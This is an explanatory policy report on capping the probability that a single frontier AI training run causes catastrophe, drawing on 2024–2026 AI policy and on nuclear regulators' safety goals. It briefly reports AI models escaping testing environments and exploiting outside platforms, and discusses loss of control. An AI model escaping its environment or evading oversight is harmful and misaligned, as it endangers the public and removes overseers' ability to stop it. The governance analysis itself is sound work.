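# Setting a tolerable-risk limit for individual frontier AI training runs

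## What a risk limit for a single training run is

A risk limit for a single training run is a rule that forbids an AI developer from carrying out the run unless the probability that it leads to a catastrophe is below a stated number. Some regulators of nuclear reactors, aircraft and rocket launches already use such limits. The proposal is to treat training a powerful AI model the same way, as a hazardous activity that may go ahead only after someone has shown that the danger is small enough.

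The limit concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable models of their time. Such a model can write text and code and, increasingly, operate a computer by itself. Nobody can list in advance everything people will do with it, so its dangers are harder to bound than those of a single-purpose machine.

### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is a neural network, a large mathematical structure whose behaviour depends on numbers called weights, which set how strongly each part of the network influences the others. Training adjusts these weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment written with guidance from over 100 experts, describes pre-training as the stage in which developers expose the model to billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound,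 from which it learns general patterns. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

Post-training then refines the model. An important method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The reward may be based on human preferences or on an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right. Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the model performs as they want.

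From here on, a training run means one continuous programme of computation that changes a model's weights, whether by pre-training or by reinforcement learning. One finished model may therefore come from several runs. A covered run is one that the limit applies to.

Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. That figure includes data and specialised staff as well as computing, so a single run costs less, but a run that uses a hundred thousand chips for months must account for much of it. Abandoning a run halfway would lose a developer money and time, which gives it a strong motive to argue that the risk is low. The expense also limits the largest runs to a few organisations, which keeps the number of runs small enough for a regulator to count.

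### How a run could lead to catastrophe

People might misuse the finished model, in which case the harm would come from a deliberate act after the run, not from the run itself. The usual worry is that a model could help a novice build a biological weapon, or help an attacker break into the computers that run essential services. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons.

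Theft of the weights is a separate danger. A thief who copies the weights gets the model without the protections the developer put around it, such as filters that block dangerous requests. Theft can happen before any release, because the weights are usable once training has progressed far enough. After a theft, the developer has no reliable way to recover every copy.

The model might also do serious harm on its own, by pursuing an objective in a way that its developers did not intend and cannot stop. Like theft, this can happen during the run. In reinforcement learning, a model often runs code and uses software tools, and if the barriers around it are weak, it may reach systems outside the training environment. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI named frontier reinforcement learning runs and internal use of frontier models as its highest-risk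 work, because both can combine advanced abilities with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks.

The chance of any of this happening depends heavily on the precautions people take. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. Amodei runs Anthropic, another frontier developer, and has an interest in the view that careful companies can build AI safely. The point still holds, and it means that a limit on the probability of catastrophe can only apply to a run together with its safeguards. The same computation might exceed the limit in a poorly guarded data centre and fall well below it in a secure one.

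### Risk, and three kinds of threshold

ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide to writing safety standards, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Safety engineers use the word in this sense, while in ordinary speech it often means only the chance that something goes wrong. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this definition with the one in ISO 31000, a general management standard, where risk is the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, including good effects. A company using that broader definition could count a late product among its risks. The paper favours the narrower definition for frontier AI, where the main aim is to protect human life. The narrower definition is also the right one for a limit on catastrophe.

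A regulator therefore has to specify the harm as well as its probability when setting a limit. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a brief power cut is a very different risk from a 1 in 1,000 chance of a million deaths. Multiplying the probability by the size of the harm is not enough to compare risks either. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a million deaths and the certainty of a thousand deaths both average a thousand deaths, but many people would not regard them as equally bad.

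A risk threshold is a limit on the probability of harm of a stated severity. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, the OECD's account of an expert meeting, gives an example from aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration holds that failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour.

A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which specified safeguards become necessary. OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, has one called "Critical" for cybersecurity. In August 2026 the company determined that its forthcoming model Astra might have reached that threshold. OpenAI then required its strictest security for work involving Astra, and extended its monitoring to all use of the model with tools. Evidence about what the model could do was enough to trigger these measures,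 so no one had to estimate how likely a disaster was.

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a model receives closer scrutiny. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets one at 10^25 arithmetic operations. A general-purpose model trained with more than that falls by default into a class with extra duties.

Among these thresholds, the ones that are easier to measure are less closely tied to the harm people fear. A developer can estimate how much computation a run will use before it starts, but that figure is a poor guide to what the model will be able to do and no guide to how well anyone will guard it. Capability tests are more closely related to the danger, but they don't measure who will have access to the model or whether the safeguards will hold. Only a risk threshold refers to the harm itself, and using one requires somebody to estimate a probability.

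Regulators can combine risk limits with capability thresholds. A government might decide what probability of catastrophe it will tolerate, ask experts which abilities would push a model past that point, and write those abilities into the rules as capability thresholds. Several participants at the OECD meeting found it difficult to translate risk into capabilities in this way. A risk limit for each training run doesn't require this translation, because the run's estimated risk is compared directly with the limit.

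### Per event, per year and in total

A probability also needs a unit. Rocket launches make the simplest case, with invented figures. Suppose a regulator allows each launch a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a bystander. This is a limit per event, and it puts no ceiling on the danger to the public, because it does not restrict how many rockets fly. With ten launches a year, all exactly at the limit and independent of one another, the chance of at least one fatal accident in a year is about 1 in 1,000. With a hundred launches a year it is about 1 in 100. Over ten years at that pace a thousand rockets go up, and the chance of at least one fatal accident comes to

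1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.095,

or nearly 1 in 10. Every launch has complied with the rule.

An annual limit closes this gap by capping the combined risk from all launches in a year. The regulator then has to keep count of the launches, and each operator's allowance depends on how many others want to fly. A total limit caps the risk over a longer period or the life of a programme. If the regulator tolerates a 1 in 100 chance of a fatal accident across the decade and expects a thousand launches, each may carry a risk of only about 1 in 100,000, a tenth of what the original rule allowed.

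A risk limit for a single training run applies per event, like the limit for a single launch. The public, however, has reason to care about the total risk across all runs. If a disaster is bad enough that nobody could recover from it, it is little comfort that each earlier run looked acceptable on its own.

### From the Seoul commitments to December 2026

The idea that AI developers should set in advance a level of danger they will not accept became an international commitment at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. Sixteen companies signed up, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and China's Zhipu.ai, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). In the full text, archived by AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies promised to set thresholds at which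 severe risks, unless adequately mitigated, "would be deemed intolerable", and to publish safety frameworks explaining how they would stay below them. They also said they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation could keep the risk below the threshold.

The commitments covered training only loosely. The companies promised to assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate, before and during training". They could base a threshold on a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people used the model. A company could therefore honour the commitments, which were voluntary, without ever stating a probability. At the same summit, 27 nations also agreed to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

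Researchers meanwhile began to propose explicit probabilities, as older industries do, and some suggested figures. In a discussion the OECD published at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, some experts were wary of the comparison because frontier models are new and keep changing, there are few past incidents to learn from, and a general-purpose system has no fixed set of uses. Other participants replied that nuclear power was also new when its engineers started to discuss thresholds. That example shows that an industry can begin the discussion before it has a long accident record, but not that its early estimates will be good.

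Companies mostly chose capability thresholds. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded such documents, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because the thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition. Those grades date from December 2025 and apply to what companies had written down, which may differ from what they did.

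In 2026 the debate focused more on individual training runs. In August OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment while it strengthened its safeguards, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. The following month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) set out the company's request for mandatory, capability-based national rules and for shared standards on when development should slow or stop.

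At the end of November Amodei proposed legislation built on five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits to prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He also revealed a training delay at Anthropic (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). At about the same time, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, and for requiring developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, called this a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That is too harsh, since the plan would make each further step conditional on evidence. But "sufficient"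 safeguards leave open the same question that "acceptable" risk did in the older frameworks.

As of early December 2026, a probability limit for each training run still appears to be only a proposal. Leading developers now publicly accept that a run may have to wait for evidence of safety, and they describe that evidence mainly in terms of capabilities and safeguards. Risk assessment, the first item on Amodei's list, would be the natural place for a numerical limit, but a law can require a company to assess a risk without setting a limit on it.

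### Three tests and a running example

Whether such a cap would work comes down to three properties.

A limit is coherent if it has a definite meaning and the total risk it permits across runs is acceptable. It must specify which harms it covers, over what period, and what counts as part of the run. As the rocket launches illustrate, a rule can be clear about each event and still permit a total risk that nobody would have agreed to.

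A risk limit is estimable if evidence can show which side of it a run falls on, even without an exact figure for the run's risk. If the limit is 1 in 1,000 and all the credible estimates lie between 1 in 50 and 1 in 200, the run exceeds the limit, even though experts disagree about by how much. Evidence cannot settle the question when the credible estimates fall on both sides of the limit, or when the limit is so small that no available test could distinguish a run just below it from one far above it.

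A risk limit is enforceable if someone can detect and stop a breach. OpenAI's pause in August shows that a developer can halt reinforcement learning on its own models when it wants to. If the developer wanted to continue, a regulator would need to find out about the run and have the power to end it.

The following steps apply these questions to an invented example. A government expects 200 covered runs over ten years. For that period, it sets a total limit of 1 in 1,000 on the probability that covered runs cause a disaster killing at least one million people. These numbers are meant to illustrate the method and are not recommendations.

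## Deciding which harms and which runs the limit covers

In the running example, the government caps the probability that covered runs cause a disaster killing at least one million people. That wording leaves open what counts as a disaster, when a run has caused one, and where one run ends and the next begins. Two honest analysts who answer these questions differently can give probabilities for the same run that differ by a factor of fifty or more.

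### Choosing the harm

Deaths are the obvious harm to count, but Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in a paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI, list injuries and economic damage as other possible measures. They add that a limit can instead refer to a harmful event, such as a successful cyberattack or the acquisition of a biological weapon.

Limiting an event of that kind has a practical attraction. Researchers can test whether a model helps people with the steps towards a weapon, and nobody can run a test for a million deaths. The trouble is that the event may be a long way from the harm. The same paper imagines a company that accepts an added 0.01% chance of a malicious actor acquiring a biological weapon with its system's help. If 1 in 50 such acquisitions ended in a million deaths, the company would be accepting a 1 in 500,000 chance of that disaster. If half of them did,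 the chance would be 1 in 20,000. (Both fractions are invented, and real ones would be very hard to find.)

Counting financial damage toward the limit creates a different problem. California's legislators set the threshold for catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. A widespread computer failure can cost a billion dollars without killing anyone. A single probability limit that covers both conditions would therefore mostly measure the chance of an expensive outage, and a developer could spend its safety budget on preventing outages without reducing the chance of mass death.

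The minimum severity a limit covers also affects how much evidence is available. Smaller disasters are more common, so a limit that starts at 50 deaths gives analysts more incidents and near misses to learn from. A limit that starts at a million deaths is closer to what people fear most, but analysts have almost no relevant events to study.

Death counts are a poor measure of two harms, extinction and irreversible loss of control. Extinction would pass any threshold, but a rule that covers every event with at least a million deaths treats it as no worse than a disaster that kills a thousandth as many people. Loss of control, where people can no longer shut an AI system down or undo what it has done, might kill nobody for years, so a limit based on deaths might not be triggered until it was too late to act. A regulator concerned about these outcomes needs separate limits for them, and a definition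 of loss of control that an investigator could apply.

### Harm during the run and harm after it

The narrowest rule counts only harm that happens during the run. Such harm is possible. The Governor of California refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited vulnerabilities on outside platforms (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Those escapes happened in testing, but the barriers around reinforcement learning can have the same faults. But this rule ignores nearly all misuse and most theft, so a developer could train an extremely dangerous model and still comply, as long as the model caused no harm during the run.

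Counting from the day of release is no better, because developers use models internally first. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Anthropic had three models, dated August, September and November 2026, still unreleased in early December. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model. The scores don't show how heavily Anthropic uses these models. But a rule that starts at release would count a developer's most capable model as carrying no risk until it was released.

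If the limit covers a model's release, it has to cover misuse, so analysts must predict what strangers will do with the model. Ziosi and colleagues argue that developers must include foreseeable misuse, as well as intended use, in the scope of a risk assessment. They also find that most organisations don't list misuse scenarios systematically and that methods for anticipating misuse are immature. Including release is therefore more sensible than leaving it out, but it makes the limit harder to apply.

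The limit also needs an attribution period, the number of years over which harms count towards a run. Weights do not wear out, so a stolen copy can do harm a decade later, which a short period would miss. But a long period requires analysts to forecast defences, laws and rival models far into the future, and most of those forecasts will be poor. One reason for choosing a moderate period is that an old model usually matters less once stronger ones are widely available.

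The table uses invented probabilities to show how much these choices matter for a single hypothetical run. Each row includes everything in the rows above it, and the final row also lowers the severity.

| What the rule counts | Probability for the same run |
|---|---|
| A million deaths, from harm during training only | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Also harm from internal use, for two years | 1 in 200,000 |
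| Also misuse after release, for two years | 1 in 50,000 |
| Also theft of the weights, for two years | about 1 in 33,000 |
| All of these, for ten years | about 1 in 17,000 |
| All of these, for ten years, from 50 deaths upwards | 1 in 200 |

With a per-run limit of 1 in 100,000, this run passes if the rule covers risk only through internal use and fails if it also covers release, even though the computation and safeguards are the same. Two published risk figures are therefore comparable only if they refer to the same harm over the same years.

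An attribution rule must also count each disaster exactly once. Suppose an attacker uses a model that a small company made by adapting a larger company's model. The regulator would overstate the total risk across runs if it attributed the full risk to both companies, and understate it if it attributed the risk to neither. The regulator must also choose between measuring a run's absolute risk and its marginal risk, which is the risk the run adds to that from competitors' models.

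### Where one run ends and the next begins

Defining a training run as "one continuous programme" of computation is clear enough for a single pre-training run. Developers rarely stop at one.

If a developer pre-trains a base model and then carries out four separate reinforcement learning runs on it, producing a coding agent, a chat assistant and two research models, that counts as five runs under the definition. The base model by itself may look fairly harmless, because much of what makes a model useful or dangerous comes later. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that models learn to solve science problems, write code and behave as assistants during the reinforcement learning stage. The risk of the pre-training run therefore depends on later runs that the developer may not have planned yet. An estimate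 for the base model has to include assumptions about those runs, or the regulator has to wait and assess all five runs together.

Fine-tuning by another company is harder to assign to a run because responsibility is divided. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, usually with far less computation, and it can remove safeguards that took the original developer months to build. If the original developer published the weights, somebody was bound to try this, so the risk belongs in the estimate for the original run. But if a large company spends heavily to make the model much more capable, counting the added risk against the original developer seems unfair. A similar problem arises under California's SB 53, which requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or "substantially modified" frontier model, according to the National Law Review.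 Whether a fine-tuned model needs its own report therefore depends on what "substantially" means.

Continual training has no natural end. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (Osogami, 2025) describes agents that work out a plan for a task, then update their own weights so that they can do similar tasks without planning. For such agents, it is hard to separate training from use. A milder form of continual training may already be common. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov infers from published data that OpenAI and Anthropic are both probably continuing to pre-train existing models, with some releases being later stages of the same training. Nesov is inferring this from outside the companies, but if he is right, "one continuous programme" could cover several products and more than a year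 under a single allowance.

In distillation, a developer trains a new model, often a smaller one, on the outputs of an existing model. The new model may need little computation, but it can inherit much of the old one's ability. Because the two share no weights, a rule that traces only copied weights would not link them.

A training run that stops and restarts should count as one run. Machines fail during a run of several months, and engineers resume from a saved copy of the weights. If each restart counted as a new run, the developer would get a new risk allowance after every hardware failure. A deliberate pause, such as OpenAI's in August 2026, should be treated the same way. If the developer changes the training data or the goal during the break, the old risk estimate may no longer hold, which is a reason to require a new estimate but not to grant a second allowance.

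### Splitting one run into ten

These boundary questions would be a matter of tidy bookkeeping if developers gained nothing from the answers. They do gain. Suppose the limit for each run is 1 in 10,000 and a developer plans a run with a risk of 5 in 10,000. The run fails. The developer now divides the same computation into ten parts, each starting from the weights the last one produced, and each adding a risk of 0.5 in 10,000. Every part is at half the limit. Together they carry a risk of

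1 − (1 − 1/20,000)^10 ≈ 1/2,000,

which is the 5 in 10,000 that the regulator refused.

Splitting a run gets around the limit because the regulator counts only the risk each part adds. The regulator could instead count the whole risk of the model each part produces. If the risk rises evenly, the developer would then exceed the limit at the third part, and splitting would achieve nothing. But a trivial update to an existing model would be assigned that model's entire risk, even if the update made it safer. The sum over the ten parts would also be 27.5 in 10,000, five and a half times the real figure, because the regulator would count the early danger repeatedly. If a limit on total risk relied on such figures, this repeated counting would use it up.

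Splitting a run into smaller ones can also take it outside the rule. If the limit covers only runs above 10^26 operations, it covers one run of 2 × 10^26 but not ten runs of 2 × 10^25.

### Other units of account

One remedy is to count by lineage, meaning a base model together with everything trained from its weights or its outputs. The whole family shares one allowance, so developers gain nothing by splitting a run, and distilled models still count. EU law already does part of this for computation, since the AI Act's threshold refers, as Osogami notes, to the "cumulative" amount used to train a model. The drawback is that a successful family could last for many years and eventually exhaust its allowance. Its developer would then have to stop improving it or start again from nothing, which would be expensive and make nobody safer.

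Counting by developer-year gives each company one allowance for all its training in a year. A company then gains nothing by splitting its runs, but it could get more allowances by splitting itself into affiliates, so the rule has to treat affiliates as one developer. SB 53 does this when it tests whether a developer's revenue exceeds $500 million. Michigan's House Bill 4668 also sets its threshold by company. It applies to developers that spent at least $100 million over the past year, including at least $5 million on one model, according to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. The total allowed risk still grows with each company that enters the field, unless the regulator shrinks the other companies' allowances.

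A company-wide count requires records from across the company. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every workload in chip-hours, with its type and the model involved, and that an auditor check the results. Their proposal is meant to slow AI research, but the same log could support a cap on probability because it would show ten linked runs as easily as one. They acknowledge that a basic version would not withstand a company determined to cheat, and estimate that extra measures could hold the error to about 6%.

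Counting by gain in capability is the most appealing remedy in principle, because ten small steps would use the same allowance as one large step with the same total gain. Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index* could be used to measure that gain. On its scale, leading models have improved by about 0.6 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. However, danger does not rise evenly with general ability. A gain of 0.1 units may be harmless at one level of ability, but at another it may make a model capable of helping a novice make a weapon. A run that removed a model's safeguards would use no allowance, because it would not raise the model's score on the index. Developers also learn the size of the gain only after training, when they have already taken part of the risk.

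OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a different measure, pre-training loss, which tracks how badly a base model predicts text (lower is better). One advantage is that a developer can forecast it before a run. Kaplan replies that it leaves out reinforcement learning. The rate at which loss falls has also changed abruptly. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that the loss of OpenAI's models, on a logarithmic scale, fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A drop of 0.1 would have taken four and a half years at the old rate and takes under eight months at the new one. A government that had used the old rate to plan ten years of allowances, one for each such drop, would have set aside far too few if the new rate continued.

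Every unit has loopholes. Lineage with a yearly cut-off looks the most workable because it deals with splitting directly and prevents any single allowance from lasting indefinitely.

### Computation as a first filter

A regulator needs a simple way to pick out the training runs that warrant a probability estimate, because it cannot demand one for every student project. The usual measure is the amount of computation a run uses, since the developer can estimate it in advance. An outsider can check the figure with a common rule of thumb, which is to multiply the number of weights by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data, and then by six. For Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens, that gives about 4 × 10^25 operations.

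Under the text of SB 53 on Counsel Stack, California's Department of Technology must consider three things when it reviews which developers the law covers: whether developers can tell before training that they are covered, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it. The definition also covers a developer that has only begun training and "intends to use" enough computation, according to the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, which matters for a limit meant to apply before harm occurs.

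The filter has become much less reliable in 2026. Kaplan disclosed in December that most of the Claude models Anthropic released this year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. That figure includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN. Kaplan also disclosed that public estimates of the models' computation have typically been too high. Better methods, rather than bigger runs, account for most of the recent growth in capabilities, Kaplan found.

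SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 training operations. A limit on individual runs that used the same threshold would miss most of the runs that produced this year's Claude models. Anthropic is probably still covered as a company, since some of its models may have been larger, and Nesov thinks the biggest ones did exceed the threshold. A fixed threshold also misses more capable models as training methods improve. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third, a threshold of 10^26 catches only models that would once have needed more than 3 × 10^26.

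Lowering the threshold to 10^25 operations would cover more of them. David Sacks, a former adviser on AI to the Trump administration, objects that this would burden small developers, because leading models use about 10^27 operations, a hundred times as much (reported in EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026)). Kaplan's disclosure weakens that comparison, at least for Anthropic, because most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26 operations, and possibly less than 10^25. The concern about cost is still fair, but the cost depends on what covered developers must do, and a short form costs far less than a full risk estimate.

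There are good reasons to keep computation as a first filter. Kaplan still calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and many new methods work better at larger scale. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) illustrates this with a made-up example in which a technique improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small run and by a factor of 4 in one a hundred thousand times larger. The biggest runs then gain most from each discovery, and they remain where a new danger is most likely to appear first.

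The amount of computation used in a training run cannot establish whether the run is acceptable. Schuett, Choi and colleagues surveyed 166 experts in 2024 for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025). The experts were divided over what role compute thresholds should play, but widely agreed that such a threshold should not by itself determine whether a risk is unacceptable. A threshold on training compute also misses abilities that come from extra computation during use, which is Osogami's main objection. A sensible rule would require a yearly review of the threshold and also cover any run that the developer expects to match its best existing model, whatever the run's size.

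### Fixing the running example

In the running example, the limit covers the death of at least one million people in one connected chain of events. Loss of control counts only if it leads to those deaths. Excluding other cases of loss of control keeps the arithmetic simple, but it is a real omission.

The limit applies to each covered run. A training run is covered if it uses more than 10^25 operations or if its developer expects the resulting model to match the best models of the time. Anything that the developer or its affiliates train from the run's weights or outputs within twelve months of the run's start counts as part of the same run, including restarts, reinforcement learning and distilled models. Training that continues after twelve months counts as a new covered run. The government expects 200 covered runs in ten years.

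For each covered run, the limit includes harm during training and harm from the model's internal use, release or theft, until five years after the run's twelve months end. The regulator counts each disaster once, against the covered run that produced the model involved. If another company has adapted or distilled that model, the disaster still counts against the original run unless the other company's training was itself a covered run. The total limit of 1 in 1,000 applies to all 200 runs begun in the decade, so harm from the last of them can count toward it for up to six years after the decade ends.

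## How safety regulators choose a tolerable level of risk

The total limit in the running example, 1 in 1,000 over ten years, is invented, but regulators of older hazards had to choose real limits. They couldn't calculate the right answer, because how much danger people should accept is partly a question of values. Instead they relied on comparisons, mainly with the risks of ordinary life, the cost of further safety, and the dangers people already seem willing to accept.

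Regulators' numerical limits mostly apply to individual risk, the yearly probability that a hazard kills a particular exposed person. Accidents that kill many people at once need a separate kind of limit.

### A thousandth of everyday risk

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required regulators to ensure "adequate protection" of the public but did not define the term. For the next two decades engineers designed reactors to withstand pessimistic hypothetical accidents, and nobody stated how much risk remained. In 1979 a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and a presidential commission urged the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to state more clearly how safe it wanted reactors to be. Seven years of proposals, workshops and trials followed, according to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025).

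In August 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted two qualitative safety goals. The first is that a nuclear plant should add no significant risk to any individual's life and health. The second is that its risk to society should be comparable to or lower than that of competing ways to generate electricity, and should not add significantly to other risks. The NRC then set two numerical objectives, each allowing a plant to add 0.1% to a risk that people near it already face. Guidance that the NRC endorsed in 2020 expresses these objectives as yearly probabilities, and dividing each probability by 0.1% gives the existing risk it assumes.

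| | Prompt death in an accident | Death from cancer |
|---|---|---|
| People considered | Average person within one mile | Population within ten miles |
| Existing yearly risk | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 500 |
| Added yearly risk allowed (0.1%) | 1 in 2,000,000 | 1 in 500,000 |

The distances affect how strict the objectives are. An earlier draft averaged the cancer risk over everyone within 50 miles. That would have made the objective easier to meet, because people far from the plant would receive little radiation and lower the average.

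No one can observe a yearly risk of 1 in 2 million, so engineers work with events inside the plant. The NRC's benchmark for severe damage to the reactor core is 1 in 10,000 per year of operation. The containment, the sealed structure around the reactor, should then fail in no more than one in ten of those accidents. Multiplying the two gives

1/10,000 × 1/10 = 1/100,000

a year for a large early release, meaning a major escape of radioactive material before the neighbours have evacuated. The NRC's staff proposed the same figure in 1997, because existing risk studies indicated that it would satisfy the objective for prompt deaths. For that to be true, a release must kill the average person within a mile with a probability of no more than

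(1/2,000,000) ÷ (1/100,000) = 1/20.

The NRC had less success with its 1986 proposal that a "large release" of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. It left the staff to define "large release", but by 1993 they had concluded that any definition would make the target several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives it was meant to serve, and the NRC stopped trying to define it. A limit on an intermediate event in AI, such as the theft of a model's weights, could be just as badly matched to the deaths it is meant to prevent.

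NRC staff use the agency's safety goals mainly to judge whether its regulations as a whole are strict enough. The NRC did not intend the goals as a pass mark for individual reactors. Its 1986 policy ruled them out as the sole basis for a licensing decision, and in 1990 it added that risk estimates were too uncertain to serve as licensing standards. A limit that decides whether a single training run may proceed would therefore be more decisive than the NRC's safety goals are.

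### Why those numbers and not others

Regulators who compare a new risk with everyday ones must still decide how large a fraction to allow. The NRC chose 0.1% because it expected that people living near a plant would then have "no special concern" about it. It added that exceeding 0.1% would not necessarily be significant. Many industry commenters preferred 1%. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade body, also started from the principle that a plant should not noticeably raise anyone's risk of death, but it arrived at a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year, which is five times the NRC's figure for cancer and twenty times its figure for prompt death.

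The benchmark for core damage was based more on engineering. In 1980 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the NRC's panel of outside experts, proposed a goal of 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. It wanted a separate limit on releases because sabotage, earthquakes and simultaneous failures would make it hard for designers to demonstrate a much lower frequency of melting with high confidence. In 1987 the committee described the same figure as a goal for "all but a few existing plants", so most of the industry could already meet it. The trade body had reached the figure by deciding that the country could tolerate another accident like Three Mile Island once in several decades. With 200 reactors, a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000 each gives one such accident every 50 years on average.

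A number chosen this way can go out of date. The sample of plants that the NRC reviewed in 1990 did better than the health objectives required. Newer designs have estimated risks at least ten times lower than those of operating reactors, and manufacturers themselves proposed a core damage target of 1 in 100,000. The NRC applauded the manufacturers but declined to make the target a requirement.

Politics and the limits of analysis shaped what the NRC's safety goals cover. Chernobyl showed that an accident can make land unusable over a wide area, but in 2000 the NRC's staff advised against a goal for land contamination because their tools for predicting it were weak. They offered the option again after the Fukushima accident in 2011, but the commissioners chose to update the guidance on costs instead. The NRC also excluded sabotage and the diversion of nuclear material from its 1983 version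 of the goals, saying that nobody had a basis for measuring those risks. A limit for frontier AI that excluded deliberate acts would not cover misuse and theft, two of the main reasons for wanting a limit.

A limit set by comparison with ordinary accident risk, like a limit on each rocket launch, does not cap the total risk. A thousand industries that each added 0.1% to the public's risk of accidental death would double it. The allowed risk also rises when ordinary life becomes more dangerous, and it is hard to see why more road deaths should justify less safe reactors.

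### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The 1986 policy statement was unchanged when the NRC published its history in August 2025, but related rules have since begun to change.

The final version of Part 53, a licensing framework for any type of reactor, appeared on 25 March 2026. NEI Magazine (2026) reported that it would take effect 30 days after its scheduled publication on 3 April. Applicants who use it must propose their own measure of a plant's total risk and a target for it. The NRC (2026) said in its replies to public comments that the 0.1% objectives are one acceptable choice and that applicants may suggest others. NRC officials changed a proposal on health objectives before the final version, according to ANS's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*, but the objectives were optional in both the draft and the final rule.

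Commenters objected for opposing reasons. One wanted the objectives written into the rule to protect public health, and another wanted them dropped for plants whose worst accidents would expose neighbours to very little radiation. A third predicted that applicants would use the old objectives anyway, because earlier risk measures had taken years to develop and approve. That seems likely, and it would keep the 1986 figures in use as a default. The NRC replied to several of these comments that no single requirement determines whether a plant is "safe enough".

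Larger changes are pending. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations (Executive Order 14300), and the agency had proposed nearly all of the new rules by September 2026, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules*. One 553-page proposal would revise reactor licensing (Patel 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*) for existing plants as well as new applicants (gHale 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*).

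The NRC also plans to drop the principle that radiation exposure should be "as low as reasonably achievable", which has guided American practice for 50 years, according to ABC News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (2026). The change was still pending in late August (Brumfiel, *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*, 2026). Without that principle, an operator would still have to keep doses below the legal limits but would have less reason to reduce them further. British regulators rely mainly on the duty to reduce risk further.

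### Bands and the duty to do better

The British scheme grew out of a public inquiry into a proposed reactor at Sizewell, in Suffolk. The inspector who led the inquiry recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national safety regulator, publish its view of tolerable risk. HSE did so in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised in 1992) and extended the approach to other industries in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001).

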